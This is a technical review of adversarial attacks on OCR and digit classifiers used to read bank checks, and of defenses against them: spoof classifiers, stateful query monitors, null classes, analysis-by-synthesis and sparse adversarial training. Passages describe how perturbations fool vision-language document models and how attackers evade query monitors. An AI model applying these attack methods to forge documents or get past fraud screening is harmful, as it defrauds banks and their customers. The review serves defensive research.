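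*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a real attacker's position, which is also the least successful. The attack on DeepSeek-OCR used only the text the system returned, with no confidence scores. It makes two versions of the page, one with a random pattern of faint shading added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and compares the texts that come back. If one differs more from the original text, the attack shifts the page toward that version. It tries four patterns per step for at most 20 steps, or 181 queries per page including the checks along the way.

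They measured the damage by how much of the original text survived:

```
similarity = 2M / (length of original text + length of new text)
```

M is the number of characters in the stretches that the two texts share. Identical texts score 1, and the attack counted as a success only if the score was 0.05 or below. With changes of up to 8/255 per color value, none of the nine completed pages scored that low. Attempts to rewrite chosen fields on Chinese pages didn't change the output.

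The model broke down on some demonstration pages outside the main test. On one, it got stuck in a loop and its output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411, with a similarity of 0.057. On another, the attackers wanted a particular phrase, which never appeared, but the output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151. A forger needs to control the transcription, which is evidently much harder than disrupting it.

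This unfinished pilot doesn't show that DeepSeek-OCR is safe. The attack on check software used about 57 times as many queries per check and also had the help of confidence scores. Four random patterns provide very little information about how to change an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels. The test also couldn't detect the kind of error that matters on a check, such as a single misread digit. On a page of 2,000 characters, that error would give a similarity of 2 × 1,999 / 4,000 = 0.9995, and the attack would count as a complete failure.

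Attackers with full knowledge of the model do far better. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (*Counterfeit Answers*, 2025) used PGD on 1,000 invoice pages to make two models give a chosen false answer to a question about the page. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on Pix2Struct with changes of up to 8/255, and just under 80% on Donut with changes of up to 32/255. When they made stronger changes but only within a small square in the corner of the page, the attack still worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

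The false answers were phrases such as "No Answer" and "Try later". Pintore and colleagues write that the method would extend to changed amounts of money, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Both models also performed poorly on unaltered invoices, scoring 51% and 41% on a scale where 100% means a perfect match with the right answers.

One of their results is relevant to the cross-check in check software. When the attack had to force two chosen answers from the same page, its success rate on Donut fell almost to zero. On Pix2Struct, it fell only gradually as the number of answers grew. The comparison with checks is loose because a single model gave both answers. Still, the result suggests that asking for the same information in more than one way can make an attack much harder, depending on the model.

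Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, hid their changes inside a visible watermark, the word "confidential" repeated across the page. They altered only the pixels in its letters, about 8% of the page, and calculated the changes with full access to the part of the model that processes images. They sought any wrong answer rather than a particular one. The table shows how often each model gave wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly from the clean page. The last two rows come from a smaller test.

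| Watermark | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Random changes within the letters | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Calculated changes within the letters | 96.8% | 71.9% |
| Calculated changes, page limited to 1,280 pixels on its longer side | 16.6% | 48.9% |
| The same, with changes calculated for several page sizes | 32.9% | 63.9% |

Random changes of similar strength had almost no effect, so the errors come from how the changes were calculated rather than from the watermark covering the text. Fifteen volunteers rated the pages and found all the original text, numbers and symbols readable in about 98% of ratings for attacked pages and 99% for clean ones. This is stronger evidence than most studies of altered digits offer, because they usually rely on the researchers' own judgment.

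Shrinking the page protected Qwen2.5-VL fairly well, though less so once the attackers planned for it. Pages altered to fool Qwen2.5-VL caused errors on 12.3% of the questions put to InternVL2.5, a model of a different design. That is only slightly more than the 9.5% caused by an ordinary watermark. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore have much less success.

Han and colleagues show one misread number, where Qwen2.5-VL output "100,000,000 pounds" instead of 26,761. This error would not help a forger, who would want a believable amount.

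They also attacked MinerU2.5, which first maps the layout of a page and then reads each block. The attack ruined the transcription mostly by disrupting the layout map. When they gave the program the correct layout, it read the altered page almost perfectly. If an attacker can make the program look for the digits in the wrong place, they may not need to change how any digit looks to the recognizer.

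Businesses still commonly rely on older programs that take the text from a separate recognizer, along with a box marking where each word sits on the page, and use both to pick out items such as the total on a receipt. In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen and Le (2025) attacked such programs by moving the boxes and the pixels inside them and replacing a tenth of the characters. On a set of forms, this lowered a standard accuracy score by up to 29.2 points, but moving the boxes at random lowered it by nearly as much, 28.9 points.

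On one set of receipts, replacing characters at random lowered the score by 20.8 points even with the boxes in place. These tests start from text that is already wrong, so they show how far a misreading can spread but not how to cause one by altering strokes. Nguyen and Le argue that companies keep such systems because the boxes let an auditor trace each figure back to its place on the page.

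## Detecting and rejecting altered digits before they are read

A bank can defend its check reader without replacing it by screening incoming images and sending suspicious ones to a person. SCAR's inventors patented such a system, and other researchers have tested its main components separately, mostly on photographs. The components work fairly well in the laboratory, but almost every check a bank receives is genuine, so even a very accurate screen would flag mostly genuine checks.

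### The patented system

Balkanski and colleagues filed their first US application on February 6, 2020, and an international one a year later. The US patent office granted patent 11,875,586 on January 16, 2024, according to the patent-listing website Patent Leaderboard. Robust Intelligence, a security company co-founded by Yaron Singer, one of the inventors, is the recorded owner of the Canadian counterpart. Cisco announced in a September 24 update to *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) that it had completed its purchase of the company. The announcement is about protecting AI applications in general and doesn't mention checks, so it is unclear whether anyone sells the check filter today.

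The system has a testing engine and a firewall. The testing engine attacks the customer's model to find which alterations fool it, and can produce a report on the weaknesses. The firewall sits between incoming images and the model. The model stays unchanged, so the system would suit a bank that licenses its check reader and can't retrain it.

For checks, the firewall runs two detectors side by side. One is a spoof classifier, an image-recognition program trained to tell genuine checks from spoofed ones. The testing engine supplies the spoofed checks for training. SCAR needed about 10,000 queries for each confident misreading of a check, so a training set of 10,000 such checks would take more than 100 million queries. Only someone with practically unlimited use of the model, such as its vendor, could run that many.

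The other detector looks for sequences of incoming images that could be part of an attack. Each detector scores every image, and a third model combines the two scores into one.

The made-up scores below show why the inventors wanted both.

| Image submitted | Spoof classifier | Query monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Trial image from early in a SCAR attack | 0.03 | 0.95 |
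| Finished spoof, prepared on another model and submitted once | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Each trial image differs from a genuine check by a single pixel, so the spoof classifier has almost no alteration to detect. But the attacker submits hundreds of these near-copies, which the monitor can easily recognize. The attacker submits the finished spoof on its own, so it can be detected only from its altered pixels.

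The patent text doesn't specify how the third model weighs the scores. Averaging them would give the two attack images middling scores of 0.49 and about 0.46. Taking the higher score would catch both images, but it would also combine the detectors' false positives. If each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine checks, the pair could wrongly flag up to 0.2%.

The text is also inconsistent about where the filter goes. The general description puts it before the model, but the flow chart for checks puts it after the software has compared the digits with the words. The later position would weaken the monitor, because many of an attacker's trial images make the two readings disagree, and the monitor would miss those images if it received only the checks that passed the comparison.

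The inventors report no detection or false-alarm rates. Their measurements cover only how well the attacks work, so the patent describes a plausible design but gives no evidence that it stops attacks.

### Recognizing an altered image

A spoof classifier can learn only from the attacks in its training set. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *USAD* that such detectors are usually tailored to particular classifiers or attacks, which makes them less effective against unknown ones. A detector trained on SCAR's output would probably learn to detect small bumps and notches along the edges of strokes, and might miss an attack that scatters its flips elsewhere.

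The spoof classifier is an image classifier like the check reader behind it, and has the same kind of weakness. An attacker who could see its score could use it to search for pixel flips that fool both. This would be harder than fooling the reader alone, just as changing both the digits and the words on a check so that they match is harder than changing either one, but nobody has measured how much harder.

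Zhou and colleagues detect attacks without training on them. Their method tests whether a batch of recent images could have come from the same source as a collection of clean ones. It measures how widely the classifier's internal measurements of the images are spread, and how those measurements change when it adds a little random noise. Altered images tend to lie close to the border between two classes, so noise disturbs them more.

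To decide how large a difference is suspicious, the method pools the two groups, splits them at random many times, and records the difference each split produces. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, it raises an alarm only when the real difference exceeds 95% of the random ones. It detected practically every batch of just ten altered photographs in which no color value had changed by more than 4/255.

This guarantee fits check fraud poorly. An alarm applies to a whole batch and doesn't identify the altered image. The experiments covered batches with as few as 20% altered images, while a bank might see one altered check among thousands. An innocent change, such as a new scanner, could also set off the alarm, because the method tests for any difference from the clean collection. Zhou and colleagues evaluated the method on photographs, where attacks leave faint noise all over the image. A few flipped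 pixels on a check may have a different effect.

### Watching for repeated queries

Monitoring queries has a firmer basis, because a black-box attacker has to learn about the classifier by submitting many similar images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a monitor that keeps a history for each user. It uses a neural network to reduce every image to 256 numbers, in such a way that images that look alike get similar numbers. When a new image arrives, the monitor finds the 50 most similar images in that user's history and computes the distance d to each. It raises an alarm if

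```
(d_1 + d_2 + ... + d_50) / 50  <  threshold
```

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training photographs would cause an alarm if they arrived in random order. After an alarm, the service closes the account and clears its history, so the attacker has to open a new one.

They tested the monitor on CIFAR-10 photographs with two attacks that use only the model's predicted label. The Boundary Attack, which starts from an image of the wrong class and moves it gradually toward the original, took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms. NES, which estimates derivatives from the labels of nearby images, took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks set off about one alarm every 51 queries. The monitor needs 50 earlier images before it can raise an alarm, so this rate is close to the fastest its design allows.

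Both attacks still succeeded every time. The monitor doesn't make the classifier any harder to fool. It makes the attack expensive, since the attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered image. Chen and colleagues also tried attackers who disguised their queries, for example by rotating or brightening each one. Every version still set off at least 100 alarms on average. (Slight changes in brightness would not disguise anything on binary images.)

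*Blacklight* (2020) presents a faster monitor and criticizes the earlier one for clearing its history after each alarm. Clearing the history lets most of an attack's queries go undetected, which helps an attacker with many accounts. Blacklight instead compares each image with a database of everyone's queries. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into blocks, and turns each block into a short code called a fingerprint. It flags an image if enough of its fingerprints match those of an earlier one.

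SCAR's queries would be easy to match this way. A monitor could divide a 784-pixel digit into 39 blocks of 20 pixels, with four pixels left over. Two trial images from the same step of the attack differ in only two pixels, so at least 37 of the 39 blocks would be identical. Rounding can't hide a flipped pixel, but the flips change too few blocks to prevent a match. The monitor would have to ignore blank blocks, though, because unrelated digits share many of them.

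Blacklight and similar monitors have cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). But in 2023 researchers showed that attackers can evade such monitors by adapting to them. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes this weakness to the way the monitors compare each new image with earlier images one at a time.

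False alarms are the other problem, since harmless images can also resemble each other. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tried to reduce them by adding a second check. The monitor first groups similar images, then examines the classifier's confidence scores for each group in the order the images arrived. In an attack, each query builds on the answers to earlier ones, so successive scores are related. The researchers expected the scores for harmless images, such as frames from a security camera, to vary independently. A standard statistical test for correlation over time separates the two cases.

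They hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 7,000 harmless images and repeated this with five attacks. The table gives averages over the five:

| Monitor | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: harmless images flagged | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
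| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight's very high false-alarm rates depend on the mix of images tested. Of the 7,000 harmless images, 2,000 were camera stills with nearly identical backgrounds, and Lee and colleagues found that these caused most of the false alarms. Flagging all the stills alone would give a rate of 29%. A bank would receive fewer near-identical images, but it would still receive some. A tenant may write practically the same rent check every month, and a customer whose first photograph was blurred will submit the same check again.

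The new monitor identified attacks within 20 queries on average on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. SCAR used about 137 queries per flipped pixel on the digits of a check, so an alarm after 45 queries would come before it chose its first flip. But the monitor might take longer to detect SCAR. While SCAR is choosing its first flip, every trial image is the original check with one pixel changed, and no query depends on the result of another. If SCAR tested the pixels in random order, the scores would show no correlation over time, and the monitor's second check could classify the group of queries as harmless until the flips began to accumulate.

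Monitoring queries doesn't help if the attacker never queries the bank. Chen and colleagues say their monitor can't detect an image prepared on another model, and they recommend pairing it with a defense against such images. In the attack on commercial check software, Balkanski and colleagues ran their thousands of queries on a licensed copy, so a monitor at a bank would have received at most one image per check. The spoof classifier, which has the least evidence behind it of any part of the patented design, would have had to detect the altered image on its own.

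### Letting the classifier decline

A digit classifier can also do some of the screening itself. An ordinary classifier labels every image as a digit, even random static. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, added an eleventh class, the null class, for images that are not recognizably any digit.

Roos first illustrated the idea with images of only three pixels, which can be plotted as points in a cube. The two classes were ramps from dark to light and ramps from light to dark, each two pixels long. The genuine ramps, with a little noise added, fill about 0.2% of the cube. A network trained only on ramps divided the whole cube between the two classes, so it classified some points close to genuine examples of one class as the other. When half of the training images were random noise labeled as null, the network learned tight boundaries around the genuine ramps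 and assigned the rest of the cube to the null class.

Random noise isn't enough for MNIST, because a 784-pixel image can vary in so many more ways. Roos therefore used three kinds of null image:

- random noise
- the average of two different digits, which looks like a double exposure
- a digit cut into square tiles and shuffled

He trained 30 networks on each combination, again with null images making up about half of the training set. For the attack, he used FGSM on an ordinary network with the same design and raised ε for each digit only until that network misclassified it. He then tested the networks with a null class on the altered digits.

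Networks trained on noise alone did only slightly better than the ordinary one. Those trained on both averaged and shuffled digits misread almost no digits at any ε from 0 to 1. The averaged digits helped most against weak shading (ε up to about 0.6), and the shuffled ones helped most against heavy shading.

The networks achieved this mainly by rejecting nearly every image with shading above 0.1, including many that a person can read at a glance. Binarization works much better against this kind of attack. In the similar test by Graese and colleagues, it let a network read nearly all the altered digits correctly. Most of the digits rejected through the null class could have been cleaned and read instead.

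Adding a null class causes a small but not negligible loss of accuracy on unaltered digits. The ordinary network read 99.23% of the MNIST test digits correctly, and the networks with a null class read about 99%. Roos doesn't say how much of the remaining 1% was refusals and how much was misreadings. If all of it were refusals, and each digit carried the same independent risk, about 6% of six-digit amounts would contain at least one declined digit. Results would probably be worse on dirty or badly scanned checks, because the networks are so sensitive to gray noise.

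Roos also calculated the attacks in this test on the ordinary network, without accounting for the null class, and left stronger attacks such as PGD to future research. An attacker with access to the new network could search directly for an image that scores higher as a wrong digit than as the right digit or a null.

Roos didn't test pixel flips, and his results give little reason to expect that the null class would stop SCAR. An MNIST image is almost pure black and white, so if each pixel is a direction in space, the image lies near a corner of a 784-dimensional cube. Shading moves it into the region between corners. Averaged digits lie there too, which is how Roos explains their success. But a flip moves a binary image directly from one corner to another. Shuffled digits do lie near corners, so they may offer some protection, though a shuffled 7 looks nothing like a 7 whose edges are rough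 from a few flipped pixels.

### One spoof in a million checks

Suppose that one check in a million is a spoof, and that a detector catches 99% of spoofs and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine checks. Both accuracy figures are generous, and the frequency of spoofs is a guess, since nobody has documented a real case. Out of a million checks, the detector flags 0.99 spoofs on average and about 1,000 genuine checks. The probability that a flagged check is a spoof is

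```
        0.99 × 0.000001
--------------------------------------  ≈  0.00099
0.99 × 0.000001  +  0.001 × 0.999999
```

or about one in 1,000. A clerk who reviewed the flagged checks would look at roughly 1,010 genuine ones for every spoof, and might well stop looking carefully long before the spoof turned up.

Catching the last 1% of spoofs would hardly change this. The number of genuine checks flagged for each spoof caught depends mostly on the false-alarm rate and on how common spoofs are:

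| False-alarm rate | One spoof per million checks | One spoof per 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50,500 | about 505 |
| 0.1% | about 1,010 | about 10 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | about 0.1 |

Chen and colleagues note that some earlier detectors of altered images had false-alarm rates of about 5%. They chose 0.1% for their own monitor and acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. If one check in a million were a spoof, the rate would have to be about 0.0001% for half of flagged checks to be spoofs. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run the detector on about three million genuine checks without a false alarm.

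Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. If a review costs $1, the bank spends about $1,010 to catch one spoof, while the largest gain among the published examples of altered checks was $300. But banks already review checks whose digits and words don't match. If 1% of all checks go to review for ordinary reasons, a detector that flags another 0.1% increases the work by only a tenth. A bank could also screen only large checks, where a misreading could cost more than the reviews.

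A query monitor has an advantage because an attack gives it many chances to raise an alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine deposits, independently of each other, and the bank acts only after three alarms on one account. A customer who makes ten deposits then has about a one in eight million chance of triggering action. An attacker who sets off an alarm every 51 queries is caught after about 153 queries, far fewer than the thousands SCAR needs for a check. The independence assumption underestimates the risk to genuine customers, since a customer whose rent check causes one false alarm will probably cause another the next month. The bank could reduce these repeated false alarms by exempting recurring checks whose amounts a person has already confirmed.

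## Classifiers built to resist altered digits

Screening incoming images does not make the classifier itself harder to fool, so a more robust classifier would help even against spoofs that pass the screen. The most promising one tested on digits consists of ten small models, each built to redraw the image as a different digit. Schott and colleagues typically had to change 22 to 36 pixels to make it misread an image, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. Training a network on images with a few heavily altered pixels also helps, but most of the evidence for that comes from photographs.

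### Reading a digit by redrawing it

An ordinary classifier learns what separates the digits from each other, which isn't the same as learning what a 4 looks like. Schott and colleagues' design, called analysis by synthesis, learns how people write each digit and then works out which digit best explains the image. It relies on Bayes' rule:

```
p(digit | image)  is proportional to  p(image | digit) · p(digit)
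```

The ten digits are about equally common, so the classifier's answer depends almost entirely on p(image | digit), the probability that someone writing a given digit, such as a 4, would produce this image. A separate variational autoencoder trained for each digit estimates this probability.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image's 784 pixel values into a short code, here eight numbers, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a small range of possible codes for each image instead of a single one. The pair for 4s is trained only on 4s. It learns to reproduce them accurately while keeping the distribution of codes close to a standard bell curve around zero. The eight numbers come to describe how one 4 differs from another, and the decoder turns codes near zero into typical 4s and codes far from zero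 into odd ones.

After training, the classifier no longer uses the encoders, because an attacker could fool them like any other network. It searches for a good code directly. For each of the ten digits, it tries 8,000 random codes, keeps the best one, and improves it in 50 small steps using derivatives. The digit's score is

```
score = − |G(z) − x|² / (2σ²)  −  |z|² / 2  +  constant
```

Here x is the image, z is the best code found, and G(z) is the picture the decoder produces from it. The first term penalizes the squared difference between the picture and the image, summed over all pixels, with a weight set by the constant σ. The second term penalizes unusual codes. The classifier chooses the digit with the highest score. If someone adds a few specks to a 7, the model for 7s can still produce a clean 7 and is penalized only for the specks, while the model for 1s is also penalized because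 its picture lacks the top bar.

The classifier turns the scores into confidences by applying an exponential to each one, adding a tiny constant, and dividing by the total. If the image doesn't look like any digit, the exponentials are negligible next to the constant, and every digit gets a confidence of about 0.1. Schott and colleagues tested this by starting from random noise and adjusting it to make each classifier at least 90% confident that the image was a 1. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks both gave high confidence to unrecognizable images, but analysis by synthesis didn't. It can therefore reject junk images without training on any, unlike the classifiers with a null class.

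They also tested a binary version, which uses the same ten models but first turns every pixel black or white at a cutoff of 0.5. It multiplies each digit's score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06, which they tuned to improve accuracy.

### Why a few flips shouldn't be enough

In a black-and-white image, flipping one pixel has a limited effect on these scores. If the decoder's picture differs from the image by e at that pixel, the flip changes the difference to 1 − e, so the squared error rises or falls by at most 1. At worst, the flip adds 1 to the right digit's error and subtracts 1 from a wrong digit's error, which narrows the gap by 2. This limit still holds if the classifier searches again for the best code after the flip, because a new code can only improve the right digit's score, and the flip lowers the error of any code for the wrong digit by at most 1.

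Suppose an image of a 7 has a squared error of 16 when best reconstructed as a 7 and 29 when best reconstructed as a 1. Ignoring the penalty on codes, the gap is 13. Each flipped pixel narrows it by at most 2, so an attacker needs at least seven flips. A flip has this full effect only where one reconstruction shows ink and the other blank paper, so the most effective flips make the image look more like a 1. An ordinary network has no such built-in limit, and its layers can greatly amplify the effect of one pixel.

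Schott and colleagues calculated a similar bound for L2 changes. Let r be the L2 distance from the image to the right digit's reconstruction, and d the distance to the closest reconstruction of any wrong digit. A change of size ε can raise r to at most r + ε and lower d to at least d − ε. Leaving out the penalty on codes, which makes the bound somewhat smaller, the answer can't change as long as

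```
ε  <  (d − r) / 2
```

The bound assumes that the search has found the best reconstruction for every wrong digit. If it has missed a better one, the true d is smaller and the bound is too large. Schott and colleagues argue that the search rarely misses by much, since it covers only eight dimensions, the scores vary smoothly, and it tries thousands of starting points. Their argument is plausible but isn't a proof, so the bound is an estimate.

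The average L2 bound on the MNIST test digits was 0.690 for the gray version and 0.601 for the binary one. A single pixel flip has an L2 size of 1, so the average bound doesn't rule out an error from even one flip. The made-up 7, with r = 4 and d ≈ 5.39, has an L2 bound of 0.69, but counting flips directly shows that it withstands any six. The L2 bound is so much weaker because it allows for small gray changes spread over many pixels in the most damaging pattern. Schott and colleagues calculated bounds only for L2 and L-infinity changes, so their paper doesn't establish how many flips a typical real digit is sure to withstand.

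### Results and costs

They attacked both versions with the same broad set of methods they used on the other networks. The first figure in each attack column is the size of change at which half the digits are misread, and the second is the accuracy when the size of change is capped at a fixed limit.

| Classifier | Untouched digits | L0 (limit 12 pixels) | L2 (limit 1.5) | L-infinity (limit 0.3) |
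|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 9 pixels; 19% | 1.1; 8% | 0.08; 0% |
| Binarized inputs | 98.5% | 11 pixels; 38% | 0.9; 3% | 0.34; 64% |
| Adversarially trained (L-infinity) | 98.8% | 4 pixels; 0% | 1.4; 35% | 0.34; 88% |
| Analysis by synthesis, gray | 99.0% | 22 pixels; 78% | 2.3; 80% | 0.23; 8% |
| Analysis by synthesis, binary | 99.0% | 36 pixels; 82% | 1.3; 39% | 0.44; 77% |

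The gray version is by far the best against L2 changes but does badly against faint shading. Shading all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a squared L2 change of about 71, whereas flipping twelve pixels gives only 12. The binary version erases most of the shading but is weaker against L2 changes, because an attacker can push gray pixels across the cutoff with small changes.

That weakness matters little if the scans are already black and white, because no pixel is then close to the cutoff. The relevant results for such scans are in the L0 column, where the binary version does best.

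Measuring squared differences doesn't by itself make a classifier resistant to altered digits. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which measures them against stored training images instead of reconstructions, misread half the digits when an attacker could change ten pixels. It was also less accurate on unaltered digits, at 96.9%.

Analysis by synthesis loses almost no accuracy on MNIST but requires a lot of computation. An ordinary network processes each digit once, while this classifier compares the digit with 80,000 random reconstructions and then takes 500 improvement steps. A program could draw the random reconstructions once and reuse them for every image. The extra computation would probably be tolerable for the few digits on a check. The design works much less well on complicated images, and a preliminary version correctly classified only 54% of CIFAR-10 photographs. *Adversarial Examples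 in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds that the binary version can't handle color images and that a separate model for every class becomes impractical with many classes.

### Training against flips

Adversarial training can also make an existing network more robust, but the attacks used in training have to resemble the ones it will face. Madry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only on attacks that partly changed the shade of pixels, and the threshold filters it learned did not block attacks that flipped pixels fully between black and white.

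The filters may even do harm. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found that MNIST networks with more of these filters tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that use only the classifier's answers. They trained the same type of network against several kinds of change, including changes limited by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Each flip changes a pixel by 1, so an L1 limit of 10 covers any ten flips, as well as gray changes spread over more pixels.

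| Changes used in training | Untouched digits | L-infinity attacks (0.3) | L2 attacks (2.0) | L1 and L0 attacks (10) | Attacker's choice of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| L2 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| L1 | 99.3% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

Each network mainly resists the kind of change it was trained on. For the network in the last row, Maini and colleagues tried one step of each kind of change at every stage of the training attack and kept the one that raised the loss most. This lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by about one percentage point but gave by far the best result against an attacker who can choose among the kinds of change.

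They list analysis by synthesis at 39% for the binary version and 8% for the gray one against such an attacker. These figures aren't an independent test. Maini and colleagues took the results from the original paper, which used slightly different limits and reported accuracy only for each kind of attack separately. The lowest of those accuracies is an upper bound on the accuracy against all three kinds. They also note that the original attacks had no random restarts. (Schott and colleagues do seem to have repeated the Pointwise attack ten times.)

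Training directly against a limited number of altered pixels is harder, because the program must choose both which pixels to change and how to change them. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) adapts PGD to do both. The adapted method, PGD0, takes an ordinary step that changes many pixels, then keeps only the k pixels with the largest useful changes and restores the rest. A pixel that needs many small steps to become important may therefore be restored after each step, so its change never builds up.

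*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) separates the choice of which pixels to change from the choice of their new values. The attack gives every pixel a priority and a proposed new value, then changes only the k pixels with the highest priorities. It uses derivatives to update both the priorities and the values, so an unselected pixel's priority can gradually rise until the pixel is selected. If the selection stops changing and the classifier is still right, the attack picks new priorities at random. During training, it takes 20 steps per image and may change more pixels than attacks will change in testing.

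Zhong and Liu tested the result on CIFAR-10 photographs, letting an attacker change 20 of the 1,024 pixels. They counted a photograph as correctly classified only if it survived two versions of their own attack and Sparse-RS, the random search that swaps pixels.

| Training | Untouched photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity changes (four networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
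| Against L1 changes (two networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Against PGD0 (two networks) | 77.5–90.0% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Against Sparse-PGD, also rewarding the same answer before and after the attack | 89.8% | 61.7% |

PGD0 makes the right kind of change to an image but is a weak attack, and networks trained with it did no better than networks trained on faint shading. This was hard to notice when PGD0 was also used to test them, because they still classified 56% and 61% of the photographs correctly.

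Shortening the attack used in training causes a similar problem. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) cut it from 20 steps to one in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. One of the resulting networks correctly classified 77.5% of untouched photographs and 90.4% of those altered by the one-step attack, but none under the full set of attacks, because the one-step attack altered the wrong pixels. Training is also unstable because the best pixels to alter can change abruptly after a small adjustment to the network's weights.

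Zhong and colleagues stabilized the one-step version by adding the loss on untouched photographs, adding random noise, and replacing the all-or-nothing labels with ones based partly on the network's earlier predictions. It reached 63.0% accuracy under attack after 50 minutes of training, compared with 61.7% after five and a half hours for the best network in the table. However, its accuracy on untouched photographs was only 82.5%.

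Both papers used photographs and traffic signs, so the results of Maini and colleagues are the closest evidence for digits. Training against flips should be simpler on binary digits because each pixel can change to only one other value, but choosing the right pixels is still difficult.

### Using fewer pixels in each measurement

In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) changed the network's input but not its training. Principal component analysis, a standard method, replaces the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit with 100 to 200 weighted sums, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. Normally, almost every pixel contributes to every sum. The sparse version sets most weights to zero, and Steunou and colleagues kept only about 5%, or roughly 39 pixels per sum. A small network with two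 hidden layers then classified the digit from these sums.

Under FGSM with changes of up to 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with the sparse sums but fell below 80% with the ordinary ones. At 0.2, it was around 70% with the sparse sums and close to chance with the ordinary ones. The sparse sums had an even larger advantage under PGD. The two networks were almost equally accurate on untouched digits.

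A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose all the nonzero weights in a sum are the same size and their squares add to 1. An ordinary sum then has 784 weights of about 0.036, and shading every pixel by 0.1 can shift it by 2.8. A sparse sum has 39 weights of 0.16, and the same shading can shift it by only 0.62.

The example gives no reason to expect sparse sums to protect against pixel flips. One flip shifts an ordinary sum by 0.036 and a sparse sum that includes the pixel by 0.16, but each pixel appears in far fewer of the sparse sums, so the two effects cancel out on average. Steunou and colleagues didn't test attacks that alter only a limited number of pixels. A simple cutoff seems to work better against faint shading, since Tramèr and colleagues' binarized network did well even with changes of up to 0.3.

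### Attacks nobody has tried

Failed attacks don't prove that a classifier is robust, because a better attack may exist. Most published defenses seemed robust until someone attacked them properly. Even a successful attack shows only that a change of a certain size is enough to fool the classifier, and a smaller change might be enough too.

One recent test suggests that training against Sparse-PGD holds up fairly well. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes new attacks on the two networks trained this way. The better network's accuracy fell from 61.3% under the earlier set of attacks to 58.0%, and the other's fell from 35.2% to 34.8%. Testing with Sparse-PGD alone would have been misleading, because the two networks scored at least 80% and 75% against it. Training had partly made their derivatives useless to an attacker, and it took random search to expose this.

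Schott and colleagues tested their classifier against attacks that need derivatives, attacks that need only the classifier's answers, and attacks developed against other networks. The classifier's search made exact derivatives unavailable, so they estimated them numerically. They conceded that this might still give the classifier an unfair advantage, and promised to release the trained model so that others could attack it.

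An attack designed for this particular classifier finds the most likely wrong digit, moves the image 1% of the way toward that digit's reconstruction, and repeats until the classifier makes a mistake. Against this attack, half the digits resisted L2 changes of up to 2.7 on the gray version and 2.6 on the binary one. The general-purpose attacks together lowered these figures to 2.3 and 1.3, so the custom attack was far from the best possible.

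The L0 results are the most relevant to black-and-white digits, but the evidence for them is the weakest. Schott and colleagues tried only random specks and the Pointwise attack, which stops once it can't restore any single pixel, even if a different and smaller set of flips would work. Pointwise needed 11 flips to fool the network with binarized inputs, while Balkanski and colleagues' greedy search needed about seven, which suggests that Pointwise overstated that network's robustness. If a greedy search lowered the 36 pixels for the binary version in the same proportion, the figure would be about 23. That would still be far better than an ordinary network, but confirming it would require an actual attack, and ruling out a lower figure would require a proof covering every possible set of flips.

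## Guarantees that a few flipped pixels cannot change the answer

A certificate proves that changing any r or fewer pixels in a given image cannot change the classifier's answer. One method certifies the median MNIST digit against changes to eight pixels, but it misreads more unaltered digits and must run the network about 10,000 times per image. Exact proofs for ordinary small networks cover changes to up to about five pixels.

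### What a certificate covers

Written as a formula, a certificate for image x states that

```
answer(x′) = answer(x)   for every x′ that differs from x in at most r pixels
```

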